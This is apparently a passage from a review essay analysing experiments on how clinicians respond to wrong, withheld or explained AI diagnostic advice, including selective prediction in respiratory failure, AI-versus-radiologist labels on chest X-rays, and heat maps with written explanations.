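| Diagnostic false negative rate | 39% (30 to 48) | 44% (35 to 54) | 46% (37 to 56) |
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |

The error rates come from separate statistical models, so they don't add up exactly to the accuracy figures.

The ten-point fall in diagnostic accuracy, from 63% to 53%, is statistically significant, although the intervals for the two figures overlap a great deal. Each column is based on between 450 and 490 judgements, but these cover only 23 patients. Much of the width of the intervals comes from uncertainty about how hard these patients were to diagnose. That uncertainty affects all three columns alike, so a comparison between columns is more precise than any single figure.

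The evidence that withholding works is weaker than the evidence that wrong predictions do harm. The group tested each AI condition against the unaided baseline but did not test the two AI conditions against each other. The lack of a significant difference between 62% and 63% also does not show that the two are equal, though the small gap is encouraging.

The team preregistered diagnostic accuracy as the primary outcome and chose a sample size to detect a ten-point fall in it, but the paper's main text leads with treatment. There is a good argument for this order, since patients are harmed by the wrong drug and not by a number on a likelihood scale. However, it gives the most prominence to the outcome with the larger loss and the poorer recovery. The confirmatory result is the fall in diagnostic accuracy from 63% to 53%, and the twelve-point fall in treatment accuracy is supporting evidence.

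Treatment accuracy also counts some reasonable decisions as errors. A physician who thinks there is a 30% chance that pneumonia is the cause may sensibly start antibiotics while waiting for more results. The survey counted this as an error if the panel later decided that the patient did not have pneumonia. Clinicians seem to have treated some patients as a precaution. In the earlier version of the paper, unaided clinicians diagnosed a condition in 27% of the patients who did not have it, but chose its treatment for 38% of them.

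### False alarms and missed disease

In the 28 predictions, the model mostly missed the disease when patients had it and mostly raised a false alarm when they didn't. The patients had the disease in roughly half of the cases, since giving the same answer every time, always "present" or always "absent", could have been right only about 53.5% of the time. This experiment could therefore measure omission errors, which the 2023 trial could not.

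The AI's false alarms misled clinicians more than its misses did. False alarms raised clinicians' false positive rate by 16 percentage points, a statistically significant increase, while misses raised their false negative rate by 5 points, which could be due to chance. The gap remains after accounting for how often unaided clinicians were right. They correctly ruled out the disease in 72% of patients without it, and false alarms reduced this by 16 points, or 22% of those correct answers. They correctly found the disease in 61% of patients who had it, and misses reduced this by 5 points, or 8%. Clinicians who see a high score may look for supporting signs, which are easy to find in a breathless patient with several illnesses, whereas those who see a low score may not discount signs they have already noticed. The experiment did not test this explanation.

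When the AI withheld the same predictions, clinicians made fewer false positive diagnoses than they had unaided and more false negative ones. Neither change is significant on its own, but together they form a pattern. A simple measure of how well clinicians can tell patients with a disease from patients without it is

share of true cases diagnosed − false positive rate

Subtracting the false positive rate from the true positive rate gives 33 points for unaided clinicians (61 − 28), 12 for clinicians who saw the wrong predictions (56 − 44), and 33 for clinicians from whom the AI withheld them (54 − 21). On these estimates, withholding the predictions fully restored clinicians' ability to tell patients with a disease from those without it, but made them more reluctant to diagnose anything. Their false positive rate was seven points lower than that of unaided clinicians, and their false negative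 rate was seven points higher. Accuracy barely changed because the 28 diagnoses were split about evenly between disease present and disease absent.

The two changes did not cancel out for treatment. In the earlier version of the paper, the share of patients who received a treatment they did not need was 38% without AI, 53% when the AI showed wrong predictions and 40% when it withheld them, so withholding removed almost all of the excess. But on the diagnoses for which the AI gave no opinion, missed treatments rose by 35% relative to unaided clinicians, a significant increase. Even so limited, this result means that selective prediction, which developers propose as a safety measure, increased the error that the Michigan group considers more dangerous in respiratory failure.

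### Why clinicians treated less when the AI gave no opinion

The case for selective prediction depends on the assumption that clinicians who get no prediction will decide as they would without AI. Jabbour and colleagues offer three reasons this assumption may have failed.

Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the disease was absent. To prevent this, the researchers required everyone in the withholding group to correctly answer a question about what a deferral meant before seeing any AI cases. The correct answer was that the tool might or might not have predicted the condition, and that the clinician should judge alone. Clinicians may still have forgotten this by the sixth case, when two diagnoses had a score beside them and the third had none.

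Availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily, could have had the same effect. Suppose the AI gives heart failure a score of 85 and withholds its prediction for pneumonia. The clinician has a ready explanation for the breathlessness, prescribes a diuretic and does not think hard about infection. Because the causes of this disease so often overlap, stopping at the first plausible one will leave some patients without a drug they need.

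As a third explanation, the researchers suggest that withholding a prediction made a case seem harder and pushed clinicians from fast, intuitive thinking towards slow, analytic thinking, which some research links to more diagnostic errors. On a scale from 1 to 4, clinicians rated the difficulty of the relevant cases at 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with the wrong predictions and 1.27 when the AI withheld them. This explanation is the least convincing of the three. A tenth of a point is a small difference, and a general rise in errors should have increased false positives as well as false negatives, but false positives fell. The other two explanations both predict the shift towards "no" that occurred.

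Tiredness may also have contributed, if clinicians chose fewer treatments towards the end of the survey. A group that worked through all nine cases without AI would have shown how much tiredness contributed, but the study did not have one.

An older experiment found a more favourable response to deferral. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people recruited online whether pictures from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The AI was unsure about all 80 pictures. Each person saw 20 with no message, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's prediction, and 20 with both. The note alone raised accuracy to 61.9%, from 58.4% with no message. The researchers thought participants had taken the note as a sign that the picture was difficult and concentrated harder.

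The Michigan clinicians also found the withheld cases slightly harder, but they did not become more accurate. This may be because they could nearly always see scores for the patient's other diagnoses. In the wildlife task, each picture posed a single yes-or-no question, so people had no other prediction to look at when the AI deferred. This difference fits the availability explanation, but the tasks and the people differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive. Bondi and colleagues doubted that their result would hold for other data, other uses of AI or other levels of expertise.

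Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by showing clinicians the same patient with one prediction withheld and the other two either shown or hidden. If clinicians missed treatments only when the other scores were visible, availability would be the likely cause, and a hospital could avoid the problem by hiding all three predictions whenever one was uncertain.

### Physicians and advanced practice practitioners

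About 190 participants were physicians and about 70 were advanced practice practitioners (nurse practitioners or physician assistants). Wrong predictions seem to have affected the second group more.

| Diagnostic accuracy on the wrong predictions | Unaided | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 64% (52 to 74) | 58% (45 to 69) | 62% (50 to 73) |
| Advanced practice practitioners | 68% (43 to 86) | 45% (22 to 70) | 59% (34 to 81) |

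Accuracy fell by 6 percentage points among physicians and 23 among practitioners. Most of the practitioners' decline came from false positives, which rose from a rate of 26% to 56%, but their false negative rate also rose, from 33% to 49%. Among physicians, the false positive rate rose from 26% to 39% and the false negative rate barely changed, from 41% to 43%.

These results are exploratory, and the team did not test them for significance because the groups were too small, with only 30 to 35 practitioners seeing the wrong predictions. An interval from 22% to 70% is compatible with practitioners being either badly misled or not misled at all. Treatment decisions shifted in the same direction, with practitioners losing 18 points and physicians 10, but this is not independent confirmation because the same people made both sets of decisions about the same patients.

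Jabbour and colleagues suggest that practitioners may be less confident in their own judgement, or may be used to agreeing with someone else's diagnosis because they usually work under a physician's supervision. Lack of diagnostic skill is a less obvious explanation, because without AI the practitioners did about as well as the physicians on these 28 diagnoses. If the difference is real, it probably comes from how readily each group gives up a correct answer when something contradicts it.

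Previous experience with AI made no visible difference. Accuracy fell from 64% to 55% among clinicians who had used such tools and from 65% to 55% among those who had not. The survey asked only whether people had interacted with AI before, which could mean anything from trying a tool once to using a hospital alert every day, so this result is weak evidence about whether proper training would help.

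### Whether the AI helped overall

Most of the model's predictions were good, and clinicians benefited from them. On the other 107 predictions, the AI raised diagnostic accuracy from 80% to 86% and treatment accuracy from 76% to 81%. Both gains are significant. The net effect of showing every prediction weighs these gains against the losses:

net change = (107 × gain − 28 × loss) / 135

The gain for diagnosis is (107 × 6 − 28 × 10) / 135, or about 2.7 percentage points. The gain for treatment is (107 × 5 − 28 × 12) / 135, or about 1.5 points.

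As with the 2023 trial, the gains and losses also give a break-even point, which here is the share of wrong predictions at which they balance:

gain / (gain + loss)

That is 6 / 16, or about 37%, for diagnosis and 5 / 17, or about 29%, for treatment. The actual share was lower, at 28 / 135, or 21%, which left the AI some margin in both, but less for treatment.

The gains and losses are estimates, and the break-even point is sensitive to them. If the true diagnostic loss were 15 points instead of 10, the AI would break even when 29% of predictions were wrong, rather than 37%. The calculation also describes a mixture of two groups of predictions, one nearly always wrong and the other, the 107 "correct" predictions, right about 91% of the time. The model's true error rate was therefore somewhat higher than 21%, and the true error rate at break-even would also be higher than 37% or 29%.

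The calculation also assumes that clinicians would rely on the AI equally however often it was wrong, which is unlikely over months of use. Clinicians who learned that an AI was wrong a third of the time would presumably discount it. If they discounted good and bad predictions equally, the gain and the loss would shrink by the same proportion, and the break-even point, which depends only on their ratio, would not change. If they became better at spotting bad predictions, the AI could be wrong more often and still help. If the AI were very accurate, clinicians might stop checking it, and each of its rare mistakes could then lower accuracy by more than ten points.

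In laboratory work on simpler tasks, aids start to help at a similar level of accuracy. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people a yes-or-no detection task with an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time, and found that the 85% and 96% aids improved performance. The Michigan break-even points, 63% and 71% correct, fall between the 60% and 85% aids. In earlier studies, people using such aids performed well below the best possible level. The Michigan clinicians did too, scoring 81% on treatment decisions where the model was right 91% of the time.

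### Why a wrong prediction cost more than a correct one gained

Wrong predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 10 points and correct ones raised it by only 6, mostly because accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. Clinicians already got 80% of the easier diagnoses right on their own, so correct advice could add at most 20 points. It added 6, or 30% of the possible gain. They got 63% of the harder diagnoses right on their own, and wrong advice lowered this by 10 points, or 16% of the possible loss. Correct advice therefore changed a larger share of the answers it could change, which suggests that clinicians had some ability to tell it from wrong advice. The evidence for this is weak, however, because the two shares are almost equal for treatment, at 21% and 19%.

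Bondi and colleagues found the same imbalance and gave the same reason. When their participants saw only the AI's prediction, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 8.7 points and correct ones raised it by 5.1. People and the AI tended to find the same pictures difficult. Most people already agreed with the AI on the pictures it got right, so its predictions could change few answers there. On the pictures it got wrong, people were close to guessing, so its predictions could change more. The gain and the loss were each about a sixth of the maximum possible, so participants seem to have followed correct and wrong predictions about equally.

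Clinical AI models tend to fail on ambiguous cases, where clinicians are most open to suggestion. In the wildlife experiment, the AI's prediction swayed people's answers more than twice as often when their confidence was low. A model that made its mistakes on cases clinicians find easy would be fairly safe, because they would be sure enough to overrule it.

### The net effect for different users

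If the subgroup estimates are taken at face value, the AI was of no use to the advanced practice practitioners. Good predictions raised their diagnostic accuracy by 6 points, from 76% to 82%, and bad ones lowered it by 23, so that

(107 × 6 − 28 × 23) / 135 = 0

Their break-even point was about 21% wrong predictions, the same share as in the experiment. Physicians gained 5 points from correct predictions and lost 6 from wrong ones, which gives a net gain of about 2.7 points and a break-even point of 45%. The intervals are too wide for these numbers to support a purchasing decision. But they do show that the same software can be worth having for one group of staff and not for another, even if both benefit equally from its correct predictions.

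A 2026 simulation, *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, finds a similar ordering by estimating how accurate an AI must be to keep the final error rate below a chosen target. To keep errors under 10%, novices doing highly complex tasks needed an AI that was right at least 89.4% of the time, compared with 80.6% for clinicians with ten years' experience doing simple tasks. The simulation modeled how people rely on AI using data from people who were not nurses, so the thresholds are illustrative and only their order is informative.

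### What withholding would achieve with an imperfect filter

Withholding all 28 bad predictions would have increased the AI's benefit. In diagnosis, clinicians would have kept the 6-point gain on the good predictions and lost 1 point on the withheld ones, for a net gain of about 4.5 points instead of 2.7. In treatment, they would have gained 5 points on the good predictions and lost 7 on the withheld ones, for a net gain of about 2.5 points instead of 1.5.

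But the researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, whereas a hospital's software would have to estimate which predictions were wrong. The usual method is to withhold the predictions the model is least certain about, which works only if the model tends to be less certain when it is wrong. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga Lopez, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tests that assumption on intensive care data, using models that predict several conditions for the same patient, as the Michigan model does. Another approach is to have a second model audit the first. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) proposes this partly because a model may be less accurate for some groups of patients than for others, which was the fault deliberately introduced in the 2023 trial.

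An invented example shows how much depends on the filter. Suppose the software withholds 28 predictions, of which 14 are wrong and 14 are right, and that clinicians respond to every withheld prediction as they did in the experiment. The other 14 wrong predictions still reach them. The net changes are then

diagnosis: (93 × 6 − 14 × 10 − 28 × 1) / 135 = 2.9 points

treatment: (93 × 5 − 14 × 12 − 28 × 7) / 135 = 0.7 points

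This filter catches far more of the 28 wrong predictions than the 6 or so that chance would catch. Yet diagnostic accuracy is almost the same as if the AI showed every prediction, and the filter halves the benefit for treatment. A mediocre filter is worse than none for treatment decisions because physicians undertreat when the AI shows no prediction, so withholding a correct one loses its benefit and also makes a missed treatment more likely.

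The Michigan figures show no sign that withholding bad predictions changed how much people trusted the remaining ones. Diagnostic accuracy on the good predictions was 86% in both groups, and treatment accuracy was 81% when the AI showed every prediction and 83% when it withheld the bad ones.

An experiment on personal finance did find a change, but it depended on how users rated their own expertise. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight decisions on topics such as investments and debt. For about half of the participants, the AI gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. The researchers then measured how often people accepted its advice on the last two. Among those who rated their financial expertise highly, acceptance was 53.3% if the AI had sometimes abstained and 38.2% if it had always advised.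 Among the rest, it was 68.1% if the AI had sometimes abstained and 73.4% if it had always advised, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts may have found an adviser less tiring when it did not comment on everything.

If physicians reacted like those experts, selective prediction would make them more receptive to the predictions the AI still showed them. That would help when those predictions were right and hurt when they were wrong. Wolczynski and colleagues made sure that all the advice in their experiment was sound, so their results cover only the first situation.

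## Internists, emergency physicians and radiologists given wrong advice on chest radiographs (2021)

The Michigan clinicians saw numerical scores from a model, whereas in an earlier experiment Gaube and colleagues gave physicians written findings and a named diagnosis for a chest X-ray. Half of the advice was labeled as coming from an AI and half as coming from a radiologist, although human experts had written all of it. Physicians were about 40 percentage points more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the label made no detectable difference.

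This correct-versus-wrong gap depends on an unusual way of scoring, in which any disagreement with wrong advice counted as a correct diagnosis.

### The X-rays, the advice and the two labels

The participants were 138 radiologists, 80 internists and 47 emergency physicians in the United States and Canada, some of them still in training. The internists had been practising for less than four years on average, and the radiologists for about seven. Internists and emergency physicians often look at chest X-rays themselves but have less training in reading them than radiologists, so the team analysed them together as the less expert group.

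The eight X-rays came from a public collection, and each had a short clinical history. Participants could open the images in a viewer with the zoom and contrast controls that radiologists normally use. Some cases had disease in known blind spots, such as behind the heart or at the very top of the lungs.

Six radiologists checked that both the correct and the wrong advice were plausible. The wrong advice included invented findings that would have supported the wrong diagnosis if real, so participants had to look for those findings in the image to catch the mistake.

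Each participant saw advice under only one label, either "CHEST-AI", which the instructions called a well-trained deep-learning model, or "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. The instructions described both as performing "on par with experts in the field". The text of the advice was the same under both labels, so the comparison isolates the effect of the label, but it doesn't test how physicians handle the mistakes that AI models actually make.

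### What counted as a correct diagnosis

For each case, participants said whether they agreed with the suggested diagnosis, agreed with a slight modification, or disagreed. Those who disagreed had to write an alternative. The team then scored the answers.

| Answer | Advice was correct | Advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Right | Wrong |
| Agree with a slight modification | Right | Wrong |
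| Disagree and give an alternative | Wrong | Right |

The alternative diagnosis did not affect the score. A physician who rejected a false diagnosis of pneumonia was scored as correct even if they wrote down another disease the patient didn't have. The percentages for wrong advice therefore show how often physicians rejected the advice, and they may have found the correct diagnosis less often.

If, hypothetically, a third of the alternatives written by internists and emergency physicians were also wrong, their accuracy with wrong advice would drop from 38% to 25%, and their gap would grow from 38 points to 50. The middle answer could distort the gap in the other direction, because anyone who "slightly modified" a wrong diagnosis into the right one got no credit. The team has put its data files online, and other researchers could rescore the answers if the files include the written alternatives.

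### The same gap with very different skill

Gaube and colleagues reported that radiologists did "40.10% better" with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the others 37.53% better. The published shares of physicians who accepted both, or neither, of their two pieces of wrong advice make it possible to work out the rates behind these figures. Among the radiologists, 38 accepted both and 39 rejected both, which leaves 61 who accepted one:

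(2 × 38 + 61) / (2 × 138) = 137 / 276 = 50% of wrong advice accepted

The same calculation gives 158 / 254, or 62%, for the internists and emergency physicians. Adding the gaps to the shares who rejected wrong advice gives the acceptance rates for correct advice.

| | Radiologists | Internists and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 90% | 75% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 50% | 62% |
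| Rejected wrong advice | 50% | 38% |
| Correct-versus-wrong gap | 40 points | 38 points |
| Correct advice accepted minus wrong advice accepted | 41 points | 13 points |

This assumes that "40.10% better" means percentage points, which the team's regression supports. In the regression, the radiologists' odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were higher by a factor of between 8 and 11, depending on the label. A rise from 50% to 90% multiplies the odds by about nine, while a relative increase of 40.10%, from 50% to about 70%, would multiply them by only 2.4.

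The last two rows of the table look as if they should tell the same story, but they don't. Because agreeing is right for correct advice and wrong for wrong advice, the gap can also be written as

gap = correct advice accepted + wrong advice accepted − 100%

The gap measures how strongly physicians lean towards agreeing with advice, whatever their skill. A physician who accepted all advice would have a gap of 100 points, while one who never made a mistake (100 + 0 − 100) and one who tossed a coin (50 + 50 − 100) would both have a gap of zero. Subtracting the acceptance rate for wrong advice from the rate for correct advice measures how well physicians tell the two apart, and the radiologists scored about three times as high on that measure.

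The researchers concluded that participants generally tended to agree with advice, especially the less expert physicians. The first conclusion is right, but the second is doubtful, because across all eight cases the radiologists accepted about 80% of the advice and the internists and emergency physicians about 72%. The internists and emergency physicians accepted more of the wrong advice because they were worse at recognising it, and they also rejected a quarter of the correct advice. Making them more sceptical in general would lead them to accept less wrong advice but reject more correct advice.

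The internists and emergency physicians averaged about 66%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all the advice, since six of the eight pieces were correct. The radiologists averaged about 80%. If physicians' acceptance rates for correct and wrong advice stayed the same as the share of wrong advice changed, accepting everything would beat the internists' and emergency physicians' own decisions until about 40% of the advice was wrong. For the radiologists, the figure is about 16%. The scoring favours independent judgement, since it gives full credit for rejecting wrong advice even when the physician's alternative is also wrong. A hospital would still be unwise to tell its physicians to accept everything, because they would then miss every one of the adviser's errors.

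### Why physicians accepted the wrong diagnoses

Participants saw the advice with the case, before they had formed an opinion. Gaube and colleagues suggest that this anchored them to the proposed diagnosis and led them to look for signs that fitted it. Physicians usually ask a colleague for advice after looking at the case themselves, and they can question the colleague. The team therefore proposes that AI advice might do less harm if it appeared only on request. The experiment did not test this, because all participants received the advice automatically.

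The gaps were especially large in the two cases with disease in a known blind spot. A physician who forgets to check the top of the lung will miss the evidence that the advice is wrong. Estimates for individual X-rays are rough, however, because only about 35 radiologists and 32 other physicians received wrong advice on each one.

Participants in both groups were significantly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, which suggests that they often had doubts when they were wrong. The researchers suggest that an AI that reported its own uncertainty might prompt a second look in such cases. Like selective prediction, this would work only if the AI were less certain when it was wrong.

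### No unaided baseline

No participant diagnosed an X-ray without advice, so it is unknown how much wrong advice lowered accuracy compared with working alone on the same cases. The internists and emergency physicians scored 75% with correct advice and 38% with wrong advice. If they would have scored 70% alone, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 32 points and correct advice raised it by 5. If they would have scored 45% alone, wrong advice lowered it by 7 points and correct advice raised it by 30. A hospital would draw very different conclusions from these two possibilities, but both are consistent with the 37-point gap.

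The researchers deliberately left out an unaided group. They argued that checking someone else's diagnosis is a different task from producing one, and that physicians in practice can always ask a colleague, so AI advice should be compared with human advice. That is reasonable for a study of labels, but without an unaided group the experiment cannot support a claim such as "wrong AI advice lowers physicians' accuracy by 40 points".

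Measuring the harm from wrong advice would have required both an unaided group and a change in the scoring. A physician given wrong advice only has to reject one wrong disease, which is easier than naming the right one, as an unaided physician must. Comparing the two scores would therefore understate the harm.

Random assignment at least means that case difficulty doesn't explain the gap in accuracy between correct and wrong advice. By contrast, the wrong advice in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) came from a real model, and clinicians were less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong even when they saw no AI prediction.

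### Whether some physicians are "susceptible"

Gaube and colleagues gave each physician two pieces of wrong advice. They described physicians who accepted both as "susceptible" and those who rejected both as "critical". Among the internists and emergency physicians, 41.7% were susceptible and 17.3% critical. Among the radiologists, 27.5% were susceptible and 28.3% critical. Because each physician received so little wrong advice, these figures only weakly suggest that physicians come in different types, including some who always follow a machine's advice.

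If there were no types of physician, and every internist and emergency physician had the same 62.2% chance of accepting any piece of wrong advice, 38.7% (0.622 × 0.622) would accept both pieces and 14.3% (0.378 × 0.378) would reject both. The table compares these chance results, and those for the radiologists, with the actual results.

| Wrong advice accepted | Both | One | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
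| Internists and emergency physicians, observed | 41.7% | 40.9% | 17.3% |
| Internists and emergency physicians, by chance | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% |
| Radiologists, observed | 27.5% | 44.2% | 28.3% |
| Radiologists, by chance | 24.6% | 50.0% | 25.4% |

Chance accounts for most of the susceptible and critical physicians in both groups. Each category exceeds chance by three percentage points, or about four people. A standard chi-squared test gives a P value of about 0.15 for the internists and emergency physicians and 0.17 for the radiologists, so the excess is not statistically significant in either group.

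Both groups deviate from chance in the same direction, though, and combining them gives a p-value of about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. The X-rays also differed in difficulty, which makes the chance shares in the table slightly too high, so the true excess may be a little larger. Physicians may therefore have a weak tendency to respond the same way to both pieces of wrong advice, but one response is only slightly helpful in predicting the other. Internists and emergency physicians who accepted one piece of wrong advice accepted the other 67% of the time, compared with 54% for those who had rejected one. For radiologists, the figures were 55% and 44%.

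Even this weak tendency could reflect differences in skill rather than excessive trust in advice, because physicians who read X-rays well will reject more wrong advice when they see that it doesn't match the image. More experienced radiologists were more accurate overall. But none of the characteristics the team measured, including knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it, significantly predicted susceptibility, as one would expect if the classification mostly reflected chance.

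Identifying which physicians are susceptible to wrong advice would take a much longer test. The correlation between a physician's two answers was about 0.12, so a test would need about 17 pieces of wrong advice to reach a reliability of 0.7, a conventional minimum. Reliability here is the correlation between scores on two equivalent tests. If one in every four pieces of advice were wrong, each physician would have to read about 68 X-rays.

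In *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, a short account of the experiment, the team writes that "all physicians were susceptible to incorrect advice". Both specialty groups were susceptible, but 61 of the 265 participants rejected all the wrong advice they saw. The team suggests letting physicians practise on cases selected to show a system's strengths and weaknesses. If susceptibility depends mostly on the case and on luck, a hospital should give everyone that practice instead of trying to identify the staff who need it.

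### Lower ratings for AI advice, but no less agreement

Before giving a diagnosis, participants answered four questions, each on a scale from 1 to 7, about whether they agreed with the findings in the advice, found them useful, trusted the source and would consult it again. Radiologists rated the advice 0.53 points lower when it carried the AI label (P = 0.001), and they rated wrong advice a full point lower than correct advice. Internists and emergency physicians rated wrong advice only 0.40 points lower than correct advice, and the label made a difference of 0.22 points, which could be due to chance.

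The radiologists' lower opinion of the AI did not carry over into their diagnoses. In Gaube and colleagues' regression, the label had no significant effect on accuracy among radiologists (P = 0.18) or among internists and emergency physicians (P = 0.08). It also did not significantly change the gap in accuracy between correct and wrong advice. These results don't rule out an effect of the label. If half of each group saw each label, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy on the wrong advice only if that difference was at least about 17 percentage points.

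The researchers offer several reasons why ratings and behaviour might differ. Half a point may be too little to change a decision, or physicians may have given the answers they thought proper. The questions may also have contributed, because two of the four were about the adviser rather than the case. A radiologist can have doubts about consulting CHEST-AI again and still agree that this patient has a collapsed lung.

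*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reused the cases with only correct advice, and the lower ratings did not recur. This may mean that physicians forgive a machine's errors less readily than a person's.

An experiment on drug doses found a similar mismatch between opinions and behaviour. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Neither the doctors' attitudes to AI nor their ratings of how useful they found its explanations predicted how closely they followed its suggestions. A hospital that surveys its staff about an AI tool may therefore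 learn little about how much the tool influences them.

### Other tests of the AI label

Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, asked 46 members of the public to agree or disagree with advice about whether an X-ray showed a broken bone. People agreed equally often with advice labelled as coming from an AI and advice labelled as coming from other participants, but took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI advice. The researchers fitted a model of decision-making to the response times and concluded that people wanted more evidence before answering when the advice came from an AI. The delay also appeared in a second experiment, in which the human advisers were supposedly expert radiologists. Gaube and colleagues did not report response times, so their results cannot show whether physicians were also more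 cautious about advice labelled as AI.

The fracture experiment also shows how much the gap depends on the images. Its participants accepted 82% of correct advice and 26% of wrong advice, a gap of 8 points (82 + 26 − 100). Medical expertise can't explain the small gap, because the participants had none, but the researchers had chosen the fractures that were easiest to see.

The AI label did make a large difference in *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026), a survey of 372 Danish primary care physicians. The physicians judged vignettes of possible urinary tract infections before and after receiving a test result. Some were told it was an AI prediction, and others that it came from an equally accurate dipstick, a common urine test. They changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick, and about a third of them largely ignored the AI.

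Two differences may explain why this result differs so much from the 2021 result. Huang and colleagues measured how much each physician's belief changed, which can show that a physician partly discounted the advice. A choice between agreeing and disagreeing would hide this. They also compared the AI with a test that Danish physicians commonly use, whereas the physicians in the 2021 study knew neither CHEST-AI nor Dr. Johnson. Physicians may be more wary of an unfamiliar source than of AI itself.

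*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tested whether the source of wrong advice affects AI agents, as the 2021 study did with physicians. The agents answered yes-or-no questions about medical images and then received a false finding. The strongest of four models abandoned a correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when a sentence attributed the finding to a radiologist, but in only 1 of 13 when it came from an image-analysis tool. The label may not have caused this difference, because the two findings also differed in format and an agent saw the tool's finding only if it chose to use the tool. Gaube and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the label.

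Evidence from real breast screening suggests that radiologists sometimes give an AI too little weight. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a Swedish trial of nearly 55,000 women in which two radiologists and an AI assessed each mammogram, and radiologists discussed any that one of the three had flagged. They recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Yet 22% of the recalled women flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged only by one radiologist. The radiologists may have distrusted the AI, but the trial's researchers note that the signs it flagged may have been harder for a person to see. The comparison is also uneven, because both radiologists had passed the images flagged only by the AI, whereas only one had passed the images flagged by the other.

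Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists underweighted AI predictions and treated them as independent of their own information, even though the two overlap. A radiologist who gives an accurate AI half the weight it deserves loses some of its benefit when it is right and still moves towards the wrong answer when it is wrong.

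## Heat maps and written explanations beside wrong chest radiograph advice

Physicians might reject more wrong advice if they could see why the AI gave it. In the 2023 Michigan trial, heat maps restored little or none of the accuracy that physicians lost when the AI's predictions were biased. Other experiments, mostly with chest X-rays, have tried explaining the advice with written reasons, boxes, arrows, example images and ranked lists of diagnoses.

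An explanation can reduce the harm from wrong advice only if it looks different when the AI is wrong than when it is right, and the clinician looks for that difference and can recognise it. An explanation that looks equally good either way can still raise average accuracy, but only by making clinicians agree more with all of the AI's advice, including the advice that is wrong, which makes them less accurate in those cases.

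### One AI presented as four

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) gave 85 doctors and medical students 80 chest X-rays each. Most participants lived in the United Kingdom or Romania. All had learned to read chest X-rays, and some were training to become radiologists, but none was a specialist radiologist yet.

Each X-ray came with a little information about the patient and one finding suggested by an AI. The possible findings were pneumonia, heart failure or fluid overload, pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung), aspiration (inhaled food or stomach contents) and alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs). Participants rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The AI was right on 56 of the 80 images (70%) and wrong on the other 24.

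Participants saw 20 images with the advice alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The researchers told them that each format came from a different AI model, but the same image classifier had produced all the advice. The heat maps came from Grad-CAM, the method the Michigan team used. A model trained on real radiology reports generated the written explanations, which were short passages in the same style.

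Every image appeared equally often in each condition, so harder images can't explain a difference between conditions. But nobody read the X-rays without AI advice, so the experiment can't measure how much wrong advice lowered accuracy on the same cases.

### When an explanation exposed the mistake

Three experienced radiologists decided whether the advice was right, then rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct information it contained. An explanation of a wrong diagnosis can score well. For example, if the AI wrongly suggests pneumonia, the text may still accurately describe a hazy patch that would fit pneumonia. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations at the median rating, which gives four types: right or wrong advice, each with a higher-rated or lower-rated explanation.

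| | Poorly rated explanation | Highly rated explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Revealing | Misleading |
| Right advice | Confusing | Convincing |

In the example of a revealing explanation, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, and its poor explanation helped clinicians notice the mistake. In the misleading example, the AI wrongly suggested alveolar haemorrhage, and a good explanation led clinicians to agree. A confusing explanation made clinicians doubt a correct diagnosis of aspiration, and a convincing one supported a correct diagnosis of pneumonia.

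Accuracy over all 80 images did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but it did when the advice was wrong. In those cases, participants who saw text alone were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw text with a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw a heat map alone. Text did the most harm when it was misleading, making participants 10.1 points more likely to agree with the wrong advice than if they had seen no explanation.

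Heat maps could mislead too. When the quality of the map did not match the advice, meaning that it was misleading or confusing, accuracy with heat maps fell by 4.9 points. When the quality did match, the combination of map and text worked best. The published figures imply these accuracies for revealing and convincing explanations together:

| Explanation | Accuracy when its quality matched the advice |
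|---|---|
| Text alone | 76.5% |
| None | 77.3% |
| Heat map alone | 79.1% |
| Heat map and text | 83.6% |

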